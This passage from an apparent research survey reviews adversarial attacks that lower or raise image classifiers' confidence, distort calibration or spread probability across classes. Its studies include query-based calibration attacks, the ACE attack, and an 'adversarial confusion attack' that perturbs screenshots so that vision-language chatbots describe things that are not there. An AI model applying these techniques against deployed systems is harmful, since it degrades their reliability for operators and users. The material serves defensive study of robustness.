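Obadinma and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether an attacker can lower a classifier's confidence through queries. All four of their attacks keep the predicted label fixed, so none of them creates a misclassification.

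- The underconfidence attack minimises the gap between the probability of the predicted class and that of the runner-up.
- The overconfidence attack minimises one minus the probability of the predicted class.
- The maximum miscalibration attack uses the underconfidence attack on pictures the model labels correctly and the overconfidence attack on those it gets wrong.
- The random confidence attack draws a target between 1/K and 1 for each picture and pushes the confidence up or down towards it.

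The search is Square Attack with two changes. It leaves out the opening stripes, which tended to change the label, and keeps a new square only if the loss falls and the label stays the same. It stops when the loss drops below 0.01, when the random attack reaches its target, or after 1,000 iterations. The main tests used an L-infinity limit of 0.05, about 13 of the 255 brightness steps, on 500 test pictures from each of three datasets: CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), Caltech-101 (101 classes of objects) and GTSRB (43 classes of German traffic signs). The attacked models were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT, a vision transformer, each trained three times with different random seeds.

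The main measure was expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into 15 bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each. These are the results on CIFAR-100:

| Attack | ResNet-50: confidence | Calibration error | Median queries | ViT: confidence | Calibration error | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
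| None | 0.916 | 0.052 | – | 0.882 | 0.064 | – |
| Underconfidence | 0.465 | 0.540 | 43 | 0.404 | 0.572 | 62 |
| Overconfidence | 0.996 | 0.124 | 1 | 0.974 | 0.043 | 511 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.502 | 0.606 | 42 | 0.431 | 0.616 | 63 |
| Random confidence | 0.514 | 0.558 | 43 | 0.471 | 0.549 | 70 |

Raising the models' confidence did little damage because they were accurate, so high confidence was mostly justified. It even improved ViT's calibration, since ViT had been underconfident, with 93.5% accuracy and an average confidence of 88.2%.

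The underconfidence attack also worked on the other datasets, though less strongly. On Caltech-101, average confidence fell from 0.936 to 0.605 for ResNet-50 and from 0.825 to 0.536 for ViT, with medians of about 260 and 274 queries. On the traffic signs, it fell from 0.980 to 0.591 for ResNet-50 and from 0.922 to 0.498 for ViT, with medians of 103 and 88 queries. Calibration error ended between 0.36 and 0.46 in all four cases. An L2 limit of 5 gave weaker results than the L-infinity limit, leaving ResNet-50's average confidence on CIFAR-100 at 0.566. Larger networks generally took more queries. On CIFAR-100, the average rose from 61 queries for ResNet-18 to 90 for ResNet-152, while final confidence hardly differed.

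With one of the defences on Caltech-101, Obadinma and colleagues list an average of 4.5 queries and a median of 150. A median of 150 requires an average of at least 75, so the two figures must cover different sets of pictures. Neither is a reliable estimate of the number of queries needed per picture.

### How much spread the underconfidence attack produces

The attack's loss compares only the top two classes and reaches zero when they tie. It therefore pushes a correctly classified image to the decision boundary, but does not reward raising a third class's score. Average confidences near 0.5 are consistent with two-way ties.

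The average confidences on CIFAR-100 are below 0.5, so at least three classes must have shared the probability on some pictures. The spread may still have been modest. If a picture met the stopping rule with ViT's average confidence of 0.404, the runner-up would have more than 0.394, leaving about 0.20 for the other 98 classes together.

The same feature of the loss may also explain why the attack falls short of its theoretical maximum. Obadinma and colleagues prove that maximum miscalibration would raise the calibration error to 1 − q/K, where q is the model's accuracy and K is the number of classes. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 that is 0.99, but the attack reached 0.606, and they attribute the shortfall to the limited number of iterations. The bound assumes that every correct answer falls to a confidence of 1/K, or 0.01, which the loss does not require. If every correct answer ended in a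 two-way tie at 0.5 and every wrong answer had full confidence, the calibration error would be only about 0.56. A longer search would therefore not necessarily get much closer to the bound. Their tests support this, since calibration error levelled off at around 500 iterations and the underconfidence attack gained little from a larger budget.

Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. In a separate test, Obadinma and colleagues started with images classified at about 90% confidence and moved that confidence by ten percentage points. On CIFAR-100, lowering it took an average of 8.5 queries for ResNet-50 and 20 for ViT, while raising it took 36.5 and 884. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) similarly found that, on networks whose weights are treated as uncertain, raising entropy was easier than lowering it.

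Arithmetic explains part of this asymmetry. Going from 0.90 to 0.80 lowers the log-odds of the leading class by 0.81, whereas going from 0.90 to 0.99, where the upward attack on ResNet-50 ended, raises them by 2.40. From a starting confidence of 0.80, the downward and upward steps are closer in size (0.54 and 0.81), and so were ResNet-50's query counts (6.5 and 9.8). Arithmetic isn't the whole explanation, because ViT still needed about six times as many queries to go up from 0.80 as to go down.

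Holding the label fixed also limits how far an attack can lower confidence. A full-access version of the underconfidence attack left ResNet-50's average confidence on CIFAR-100 at 0.747, much higher than the black-box version did. Obadinma and colleagues think the most effective gradient steps were the ones likely to flip the label, which the attack had to avoid. An attacker who wants a wrong label could use those steps, but would then have to keep confidence in the new top class from rising too far.

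### Defences against calibration attacks

Obadinma and colleagues tested defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, the attack left the undefended model with a calibration error of 0.606. Ordinary recalibration did not help. The error was 0.643 with temperature scaling and 0.681 with a method that fits a smooth correction curve. Two training methods meant to improve calibration or generalisation gave errors of about 0.60 and 0.61. Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked pictures, reduced the error to 0.431, while a version that trained on calibration attacks reduced it only to 0.504. Three models from a public leaderboard of robust classifiers had errors between 0.21 and 0.25, but their accuracy was only 62% to 69% and they were poorly calibrated before any attack.

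Two defences that process the model's outputs did about as well as the leaderboard models, without their loss of accuracy. One slightly alters the returned scores to misdirect the attacker's search, and ended at 0.225. The other, compression scaling, was proposed by Obadinma and colleagues, and ended at 0.218 on ResNet-50 and 0.137 on ViT. It compresses the whole range of confidence into the top three or four of 15 bins, on the reasoning that an accurate model's low scores are probably caused by an attack.

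That reasoning depends on the label being right. Compression scaling would raise the reported confidence of a wrong answer from 0.19 to at least 0.73, so a system that rejects everything below 0.5 would accept it. Obadinma and colleagues note that an operator can still filter out the lowest-ranked share of predictions, because the scaling largely preserves the order of the scores.

### Class drift and its price

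Attacks that do change the label may spread probability as a side effect. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) argue that an attack which only lowers the true class's probability suffers from *class drift*. The freed probability scatters over the other classes, no single one gains enough to take the lead, and the attacker wastes queries. Their remedy, OTS, runs the ordinary attack briefly, identifies the most probable wrong class, and uses the remaining query budget to raise that class's probability.

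They tested OTS on five ImageNet classifiers with 100 pictures each, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and, for SimBA and Square Attack, up to 10,000 iterations. Square Attack ran with cross-entropy in place of its default margin loss, because the margin already follows the leading wrong class. Each picture also went through an "oracle" run, which aimed from the start at the class that the ordinary attack had eventually reached. These are the shares of pictures, in per cent, whose label each attack changed:

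| Classifier | SimBA | SimBA with OTS | Square Attack (cross-entropy) | Square Attack with OTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77 | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 | 85 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-16 | 84 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 43 | 70 | 81 | 94 |
| ViT-B/16 | 46 | 52 | 100 | 100 |

If each failure counts as 10,000 iterations, OTS cut the average number of iterations from 1,076 to 759 (29.5%) for Square Attack and from 5,426 to 5,164 (4.8%) for SimBA. One iteration is one query for Square Attack and about 1.4 to 1.5 for SimBA. The largest saving, 43%, came on ResNet-50. OTS came close to the oracle's success rates, but it didn't help Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients from its queries. The choice of target mattered greatly, since aiming at a random wrong class on ResNet-50 cut SimBA's success to 14% and Square Attack's to 53%.

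Some of Tariolle and Yger's results suggest that the leading wrong class is fairly stable during the drifting attack, although they describe the attack as wandering from one class's region to another. On ResNet-50, the class that OTS chose for SimBA was always the second most probable class for the unaltered image, and targeting that class from the first step did almost as well (79% against 80% in a longer test). The attack is wasteful because it accepts steps that lower the true class's probability without raising that of the leading wrong class.

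They do not report final confidence or entropy, so the spread itself remains an inference. A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a 1,000-class model gives a picture 0.90 on the true class, 0.02 on the runner-up and 0.08 shared equally among the other 998. An attacker who could adjust the logits directly would reach the point where the label flips with these outputs:

| Change in the logits | Confidence at the flip | Total on the other 998 classes | Entropy (maximum 6.91) |
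|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the true class only | 0.17 | 0.67 | 5.47 |
| Lower the true class and raise the runner-up equally | 0.39 | 0.23 | 2.66 |
| Raise the runner-up only | 0.48 | 0.04 | 1.13 |

Lowering only the true class's logit gives a low-confidence misclassification as a by-product, while raising only the runner-up's gives a boundary example. Real attacks change pixels, which affects all the logits at once, and the remaining probability usually gathers on a few similar classes, so the first row is close to a best case. The effect is more limited with ten classes, and Tariolle and Yger expect drift to matter less there.

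A comparison of losses suggests that this kind of spread might make attacks slower and less successful. On ResNet-50, with up to 15,000 iterations, Square Attack with cross-entropy succeeded on 85.0% of pictures and averaged 2,601 iterations. With the margin loss it succeeded on 98.7% and averaged 1,453. The medians were nearly equal, at 335 and 366, so cross-entropy does worse mainly on hard pictures. Adding OTS to cross-entropy raised success to 98.0%, but adding it to the margin loss changed nothing. Tariolle and Yger say that OTS is still useful because the margin loss needs the logits, but an attacker who sees the probabilities can calculate the margin from them.

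On two classifiers trained to resist attacks, OTS made no significant difference. With 50 pictures per model, SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% and Square Attack on 56% to 70%, with or without a target. On the robust ResNet-50, most attacks either succeeded within 100 iterations or not at all, leaving few cases of moderate difficulty where a better direction could help. These runs give no sign that drifting hinders attacks on robust models, but they also don't show whether the wrong labels came with flat outputs.

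An attacker who wants spread could avoid drift by using the margin loss to change the label quickly, then switching to raising entropy while keeping the margin positive. The number of queries the second stage would need is unknown. Obadinma and colleagues' underconfidence attack had median query counts of 40 to 275, which suggests that lowering the leading class's confidence can take few queries, but they had a larger perturbation budget (0.05 against 0.031) and needed only a two-way tie.

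### Several wrong classes at the top

GSBAK, an attack by Reza and colleagues, raises more than one wrong class in the ranking. It targets services that return a list of the K most likely labels, where K is the length of the list, not the number of classes. A wrong first label may do little harm in such a service if the right one comes second. The untargeted version succeeds when the true class drops out of the top K, and the targeted version succeeds only when the top K are exactly the classes the attacker chose.

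GSBAK adds random low-frequency noise to the picture many times and uses the returned probabilities to estimate which direction leads towards success. It moves the picture in that direction until it reaches the edge of the successful region. There it estimates a new direction and searches along a semicircle for another point on the edge that is closer to the original picture, then repeats the process. Reza and colleagues tested it on ImageNet and on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs that can each contain several objects.

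Success depends only on the order of the classes. With a list of two, an output of 0.97 on one wrong class, 0.01 on a second and 0.005 on the true class is a success, although the classifier is almost certain. The low-confidence misclassification in the first section's ten-class example, with 0.19 on the leading wrong class and 0.11 on the true class, is a failure because the true class comes second.

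The untargeted version still uses a quantity closer to a measure of spread than SimBA's or Square Attack's, namely the probability of the K-th most likely wrong class minus the probability of the true class. This difference is at most 1/K, which it reaches only when K wrong classes have probability 1/K each and the true class has none. For K = 5, that means a confidence of 0.2 and an entropy of 1.61. GSBAK is designed to stop far below this maximum, because it looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the difference positive, which leaves the difference close to zero. An attacker who fixed the perturbation budget and kept raising the difference would be pursuing a low-confidence misclassification, with K setting the confidence.

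## Gradient experiments: how far uncertainty can be pushed with full access

An attacker who knows a network's weights can optimize an image directly for uncertainty, and several groups have measured how much the uncertainty changes. Their experiments show which outputs are possible within a given perturbation budget, but not that an attacker limited to queries would find the same images. A low-confidence misclassification needs both a wrong label and high uncertainty. Of the studies that raise uncertainty, some count wrong labels and others measure entropy, but none reports both for the same attack.

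### What gradients give an attacker

One backward pass through a network gives the gradient for every pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this gradient once, moving each value by ε in whichever direction raises the objective. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and clips the picture back into the budget after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works much the same way but starts from a random point inside the budget.

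A query attacker has to estimate the gradient, which an attacker with full access can compute in one backward pass. Testing each value of a 224 × 224 colour picture separately would take 150,528 queries for a single gradient, and a typical attack in these studies takes up to 150 steps. Practical query attacks use far fewer queries because they accept much cruder directions. A successful gradient attack therefore shows that an adversarial image exists, but a query search with a realistic limit may never find it.

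A failed gradient attack also doesn't prove that no such image exists. Obadinma and colleagues' underconfidence attack lowered confidence less when it had full access to the classifier than when it could only query it. Some network designs make gradients uninformative without making the classifier safer.

### Uncertainty rises at the boundary, then falls

Ordinary gradient attacks mostly produce confident errors. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested three of them on CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to text, with an L-infinity limit of 1/255 and 100 steps. Across 16 datasets, accuracy and entropy both fell in most cases. The outcome depends partly on how the classifier was trained, since *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) found higher entropy under attack in a classifier trained by reinforcement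 learning than in conventionally trained ones.

In their 2023 paper, Ledda and colleagues attacked classifiers that average several predictions for each picture. One attack pushed the average towards the most likely wrong class. The variance between the predictions grew until the label flipped, then shrank as the average moved further towards the new class. The error is therefore most uncertain just after the label flips, so an attacker who wants an uncertain error has to stop early or change the objective.

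That paper covers both directions of attack with one formula, minimising γ · U(x + δ), where U is the uncertainty of the perturbed picture. Setting γ to 1 gives the overconfidence attack, and setting it to −1 gives the underconfidence attack. Ledda and colleagues implemented only the overconfidence attack and left the other to future work, so the 2023 experiments did not test how far uncertainty can rise.

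The overconfidence attack used PGD on CIFAR-10 with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255. The most effective version raised the probability of the predicted class. At the largest limit, it reduced the variance of a five-network ensemble to about 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻⁴ for a network that randomly switches off neurons, and accuracy did not fall. On a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and images from unfamiliar classes, the attacked systems eventually rejected the CIFAR-10 images first.

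### Climbing the model's uncertainty about itself

Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples*, pushed uncertainty upwards, but their goal was a wrong label. They targeted *epistemic uncertainty*, the model's uncertainty about its own parameters, which tends to be high where training data are scarce. They estimated it with Monte Carlo dropout, running each picture through the network 50 times with different neurons switched off. They then took the variance of each class's probability across the runs and averaged it over the classes.

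They attacked only pictures that the models had labelled correctly, from handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and about 54% of the CIFAR-10 test set. The table gives the share of labels that became wrong, in per cent:

| Attack | Digits, ε = 0.15 | Clothing, ε = 0.05 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step up the loss | 47.3 | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| One step up the uncertainty | 47.8 | 62.7 | 69.8 |
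| Repeated steps up the loss | 82.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| Repeated steps up the uncertainty | 75.7 | 84.7 | 85.6 |
| Up the uncertainty until the label flips, then down | 65.1 | 71.6 | 81.1 |
| Repeated steps up both | 85.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 |

All the repeated attacks stopped at the first wrong label, except the one that turns back down. In the journal version, Tuna, Catak and Eskil report slightly different figures for the combined attack (85.1%, 90.1% and 91.1%). The CIFAR-10 limit is a fifth of one brightness step, which is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record.

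Raising the classifier's uncertainty therefore produces a wrong label about as well as raising its loss does. The two gradients mostly have the same sign, matching at 693 of 784 pixels on one digit and 639 on another.

The combined attack's lead is harder to interpret because the attack adds a full step for each gradient, which moves a pixel twice as far per iteration wherever the two gradients' signs agree. Tuna and colleagues point to a digit whose predicted class changed after two iterations of the combined attack instead of four, but the doubled steps alone could explain that.

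Raising uncertainty until the label flips and then lowering it succeeded 4.5 to 13.1 percentage points less often than stopping at the flip. Tuna and colleagues explain that uncertainty can peak beyond the decision boundary, in which case lowering it after the flip leads back to the correct class. If the peak were always at the boundary, lowering uncertainty would move the image deeper into the wrong class. On one digit that the attack did turn from a 6 into a 4, the image had already passed the peak, so uncertainty fell while the label stayed wrong.

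These results do not show that the outputs were flat. Tuna and colleagues report neither confidence nor entropy. They measure variance across runs, which would be zero if all 50 runs gave every class a probability of 0.1, even though entropy would then be at its maximum. The variance is largest when each run is certain and the runs disagree.

In one case, the loss alone is enough to show that the mislabelled images were near the boundary between two classes. Gradient ascent on the uncertainty for a second digit reached a maximum loss of 0.811 and produced some wrong labels. A wrong label needs a loss of at least 0.693, so the true class still had a probability between 0.44 and 0.50 wherever the label was wrong. The leading wrong class had at least as much, which left at most 0.11 for the other eight classes.

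An average can also hide the difference between attacks that vary the wrong label from image to image and attacks that spread confidence over several classes on a single image. Suppose an attack makes a classifier mislabel 90 cat pictures, ten as each of nine wrong classes, all at 99% confidence. The labels have an entropy of 2.20, the maximum for nine classes, but the output for each picture has an entropy of only about 0.08. Low-confidence misclassification concerns the entropy of each output, so studies should average those entropies rather than take the entropy of the average output.

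### Flattening the output of robust classifiers

The 2024 paper by Ledda and colleagues implements the underconfidence attack that the earlier paper left out. The attack uses PGD to pull the output towards the uniform distribution, so it makes good progress from the start even on images the model classifies very confidently, where the entropy gradient almost vanishes. The overconfidence attack again raises the score of the top class.

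Ledda and colleagues ran both attacks for 150 steps on 8,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and 8,000 from ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255. The 23 classifiers they attacked all came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers built to resist attacks. For each picture, they used entropy to measure the width of the uncertainty span.

On four of the 15 CIFAR-10 models, entropy before the attack averaged about 0.6 and clustered near 0.1. The underconfidence attack split the images into two groups, one still near 0.1 and the other near 1.6. To reach an entropy of 1.6, a model must spread probability over at least five of the ten classes, and its confidence can be at most about 0.58. On three of the eight ImageNet models, the attack created a cluster near 5.2, where the maximum is 6.91. That is as uncertain as an even split among 181 classes, and it limits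 confidence to about 0.34.

These are the clearest measurements of how far a small perturbation can spread probability across classes, and they come from models that resist ordinary attacks. But the attack treats all classes alike, and Ledda and colleagues do not report how many predicted labels it changed.

The calibration results partly answer the question. Ledda and colleagues use a signed calibration error, which is positive when accuracy exceeds average confidence. The table shows this error for six of the models, before and after the underconfidence attack. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures the model still labels correctly under the strongest known attack on the label.

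| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean entropy span | Signed error before | Signed error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-18 (Addepalli, 2022) | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10: WideResNet-28-10 (Xu, 2023) | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10: RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
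| ImageNet: ResNet-50 (Engstrom, 2019) | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.27 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet: ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.35 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The signed error is roughly accuracy minus average confidence, so its rise shows how much more confidence fell than accuracy, which is about 13 percentage points on the first model. Confidence therefore fell partly without a loss of accuracy, as in an underconfidence attack. The number of labels that flipped is unknown.

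Known attacks on the same model find a wrong label for about 38% of all the pictures within the same budget, so many flips were possible. For many of those pictures, a wrong label and a much flatter output may both be reachable, but perhaps only with different perturbations. Running PGD with the combined score from the mathematics section, which rewards entropy and penalises a correct label, would show whether a single perturbation can achieve both on these models.

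Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects a classifier's uncertainty estimates as well as its labels. Their theory covers two classes. If the true probability of a class is z and the attacker can shift the output by β, the best adversarially trained classifier outputs z − β(2z − 1). With z at 0.9 and β at 0.1, it outputs 0.82. Because the classifier starts out less confident than it should be, an overconfidence attack is harder. The classifier also resists underconfidence attacks, because with two classes maximum entropy lies on the decision boundary, and adversarial training keeps images away from it.

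The second argument weakens with more classes, because entropy can then be high without a wrong label and low at the boundary. Ledda and colleagues found only a slight correlation between robust accuracy and a narrow span. The ResNet-18 in the table had one of the narrowest spans on CIFAR-10, although it was among the weakest at keeping its labels. Its entropy was already high before the attack, which left less room to raise it. The experiments also had no undefended model for comparison.

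One model had an even narrower span, 0.149, but Ledda and colleagues mark that result as unreliable. The model's design is known to obscure gradients, and the most damaging known attack on its predicted labels is a transfer attack from another model.

### Bayesian networks: entropy is easier to raise than to lower

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* trained a small one, with two hidden layers of ten neurons, on MNIST digits. Without an attack, its predictions should have low entropy (high confidence) on the digits and high entropy on notMNIST, a set of letters from A to J that the network had never seen. The attacker tried to raise entropy on the digits and lower it on the letters.

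An L2 limit of 0.5 was enough to raise the digits' entropy until entropy no longer helped separate them from letters. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, this limit allows a change of fewer than five brightness steps per pixel. Lowering the letters' entropy was harder, though it fell steadily as the limit grew. The study tried two objectives, one aimed at the average prediction and the other at the whole predictive distribution. They did about equally well on letters, and the second did better on digits.

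In another test, a system classified an equal mixture of digits and letters and kept only the predictions with the lowest entropy. Without an attack, it kept mostly digits and was highly accurate. After the attack, accuracy dropped sharply at every level of coverage.

That drop could occur without any new misclassifications. No digit is the right answer for a letter, so every letter the system keeps counts as an error. If the attack completely reversed the ranking without changing any predicted labels, the half with the lowest entropy would be all letters, and its accuracy would be zero. The study does not report how many digits changed label.

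It did test attackers with limited knowledge, but only on regression, where the model predicts a number. When the attacker knew neither the data nor the prior assumptions behind a simple linear model, no attempt to inflate its uncertainty succeeded at any budget. In a wine-rating task, attackers with a different network or a third of the data did nearly as well as attackers with full access. This suggests that success without full access depends heavily on the task, but neither result is strong evidence about image classifiers.

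### ACE: the same goal with and without the target's gradients

Galil and El-Yaniv tested both kinds of access on the same classifiers. Their attack, ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), treats each picture as follows:

1. Ask the target for its label, and compute the gradient of that label's probability.
2. If the label is correct, take one step of size ε that lowers the probability. If it is wrong, take one that raises it.
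3. Query the target again, and keep the new picture if the label is unchanged.
4. Otherwise halve ε and try again, up to 15 times in all. If every attempt fails, return the original picture.

The gradient comes from the target itself with full access, and from ten ResNet50 networks in the black-box version. In both versions, the attacker must know the correct answer, or at least have another model that is usually right.

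Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five networks on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over every possible level of coverage. These are the results in per cent:

| Target | No attack | Black-box, ε = 0.005 | Black-box, ε = 0.05 | Full access, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.0 | 43.7 | 45.7 | 55.5 |
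| EfficientNetB0 | 6.9 | 18.5 | 30.1 | 55.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0 | 23.7 | 31.8 | 62.5 |
| DenseNet161 | 6.7 | 21.0 | 36.0 | 52.2 |
| VGG16 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 29.8 | 57.2 |

Accuracy stayed at its original 72% to 78% throughout. When the attacker had full access to EfficientNetB0, almost all of the model's 20% most confident answers were wrong.

A stronger attack could do little more damage. For a classifier with error rate e, average selective risk is highest when the classifier is more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one, and that maximum is e + e log(1/e). For EfficientNetB0, with an error rate of 22.3%, the maximum is 55.8%, and ACE reached 55.3%. On the other four networks, ACE reached between 92% and 98% of the maximum. The average change to the images was only about half to two-thirds of a brightness step, because ACE shrank ε whenever a label flipped.

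The same ε did far less damage without the target's gradients, except on ResNet50, which has the same architecture as the substitutes. On the other four networks, even an ε ten times larger fell well short of the full-access result. A similar gap appeared when the target was a group of five ResNet50s. At an ε of 0.005, ResNet50 substitutes raised the average risk from 6.4% to 27.9%, and substitutes with other architectures raised it to 18.2%. These comparisons are the most direct evidence that full-access results overstate what a black-box attacker can do, at least when the attacker takes a single step and gets no scores back from the target to correct it.

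A larger ε did not always make the attack stronger. On VGG16, a black-box ε of 0.005 led to higher selective risk at coverages above 60% than an ε of 0.05. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that a single large step overshoots and suggest that an iterative version might do more damage.

They also attacked other ways of estimating uncertainty. When the defender measured uncertainty by the entropy of several dropout runs, attacking the softmax confidence did more damage at larger budgets than attacking the entropy directly. On SelectiveNet, a classifier with a separate output that decides whether to answer, the full-access attack raised selective risk on CIFAR-10 from 0.67% to 8.29% with one architecture and from 0.12% to 7.96% with another.

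Adversarial training gave only partial protection. On an EfficientNetB0 trained on attacked pictures, the black-box attack with ε at 0.005 reached an average risk of 12.7%, compared with 18.5% without this training. At 0.05 there was almost no difference, and under full access at 0.005 the adversarially trained network did slightly worse. These results fit poorly with Ledda and colleagues' conclusion. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that training against large perturbations may not help against the tiny ones that ACE needs. However, they tested only one adversarially trained network, and the models on the RobustBench leaderboard may resist ACE better.

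ACE produces no low-confidence misclassifications of its own. Its objective involves only the predicted class, so the results don't show how widely the remaining probability spread across the other classes.

### Maximum entropy in models that write text

Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, applied the idea to models that take a picture and a question as input and produce a text answer. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The attack alters the picture to maximise the entropy of the distribution for the answer's first token, averaged over a group of open models. The entropy is calculated over only the 50 most likely tokens, because using the full vocabulary made the optimisation unstable and using only five tokens reduced transfer.

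The picture was a screenshot of a web page, and PGD ran for 50 steps. They divided the entropy after the attack by the entropy for the clean picture or for random noise, whichever was higher. The table gives the best average ratio over four open models, two from the Qwen family and two from LLaVA:

| Attack | Any change allowed (ε = 1) | Faint change (ε = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the models | 5.08 | 2.30 |
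| Held-out model from the other family | 1.65 | 1.13 |

A patch covering about 9% of the picture reached a ratio of 3.05 with full access and no limit on the change inside it.

The ratios make the held-out results look stronger than they are. The entropy of the clean picture was below 0.6 on every model, and noise added about 0.2 on one of them. Even the largest increases on held-out models therefore probably left entropy under 1.4, whereas 50 equally likely tokens would give 3.91. The perturbation made those models less sure of the first token, but the distribution remained far from uniform.

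Hoscilowicz and Janicki also showed the pictures to proprietary models through a public website for comparing chatbots. In at least one setting with no limit on the change, GPT-5.1, GPT-o3, GPT-4o and Nova Pro each described something that was not there. Grok 4 refused to help, treating the picture as an attempt to bypass its safety rules, and Gemini 3.0 identified it as noise. With the faint perturbation, the models described the web page accurately. These tests recorded only the models' answers, so they do not show whether entropy rose inside the models.

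Much of this has no equivalent in a classifier. An answer can correctly begin with "The", "This" or "A", so a flat distribution over first tokens need not mean doubt about the picture. Because no single token is correct, there is also no margin to separate wrong answers from right ones. The model also keeps writing after the first token, and it often produced a fluent, detailed description of an imaginary scene. With open models, the highest entropy usually occurred when the text broke down into repetition, and confident inventions usually came with smaller increases. A classifier produces only one distribution, and an operator can compare its uncertainty with a threshold before acting on the label.

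## Transfer tests: whether low-confidence errors carry over to other models

An attacker who cannot query the target model can still build an image on a substitute model, check the predicted label and output entropy there, and submit the image to the target. Researchers have tested for a decade whether such images fool the target, but nearly always by counting wrong labels. The evidence on whether high-entropy outputs also carry over to the target is mostly indirect.

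### Three meanings of transfer

Suppose the substitute labels a picture of a cat "dog" with a confidence of 0.19. Three things could carry over to the target:

- the same wrong label, if the target also answers "dog"
- any wrong label, if the target answers "dog", "fox" or anything else except "cat"
- low confidence, if the target spreads its probability over many classes, whatever label it gives

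A low-confidence misclassification transfers only if the target gives some wrong label and also has low confidence.

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) defines the first two outcomes formally. Transfer is targeted if both models give the class the attacker chose, and untargeted if the target model gives any other wrong class. Both models must also label the clean picture correctly, so that the count excludes mistakes the target model would have made anyway. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser measure for its benchmark, the share of adversarial images that the target model mislabels.

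Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) define transfer in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* as the target model's loss on the adversarial image. With more than two classes, this loss can be high even when the label is correct, as Robey's nearly uniform but correct output showed.

Two attacks from the previous section were tested for their effect on confidence or entropy in models that the attacker had not optimised against. Neither test covered misclassification, because ACE kept the label fixed and the confusion attack did not involve class labels.

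### The case for confident errors

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran the experiment behind the common advice to make transferable images as confident as possible. Their attack looks for a small perturbation that also minimises

max( max_{i≠t} zᵢ − z_t, −κ )

where t is here the wrong class the attacker has chosen. The expression keeps falling until the chosen class leads every other class by κ logits, then stops rewarding a larger lead. With κ at zero, the chosen class needs only to draw level with its strongest rival.

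"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" trained two models on MNIST digits, each on half of the training data, then attacked one and tested the resulting images on the other. It varied κ, the margin by which the wrong class's score must exceed every other class's, from 0 to 40. The success rate rose linearly until κ reached about 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second model used defensive distillation, a training method meant to resist attacks, success reached 100% only at a κ of 40.

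Softmax confidence could not have predicted most of this rise. With ten classes, a lead of 5 logits over every other class guarantees a confidence of at least 0.94, and a lead of 10 guarantees 0.9996. About half of the rise therefore came while confidence was almost constant. A larger κ also usually requires a larger perturbation, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the lead from the effect of the perturbation's size.

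On this scale, both unsure errors in the ten-class example are very weak, with leads of well under one logit.

The distilled model also shows why a wrong label may transfer without its low confidence. Carlini and Wagner measured logits about 83 times larger on average in a distilled network than in an ordinary one. If the target multiplied the boundary example's logits by 83, the gap of 0.06 would become 5 and the confidence would rise from 0.51 to 0.99. An attacker who sees only the substitute cannot know the target's logit scale.

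Demontis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack. A minimum-distance attack stops just across the decision boundary, while a maximum-confidence attack goes as far into the wrong class as the budget allows. Citing earlier work, they call it "widely acknowledged" that more confident errors transfer better. Their experiments use only maximum-confidence attacks, so they do not compare the two.

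Their main contribution is an account of why transfer varies. For a small perturbation with L2 length ε, built from the substitute's gradient, the increase in the target's loss is approximately

ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where g is the target's own gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. An attack transfers well if the target is sensitive to small changes and the two gradients point in similar directions. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, how much the substitute's loss changes when somebody retrains it on different data, because an attack can exploit a quirk that the target does not share.

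The transfer tests included classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. Substitute models kept simple by heavy regularisation generally produced images that transferred better, even when the substitutes were trained on only a fifth of the data available for them. With only two classes, any image that leaves a classifier wrong and unsure lies near the boundary between them, so these tests could not show whether errors transfer when confidence is spread over many classes.

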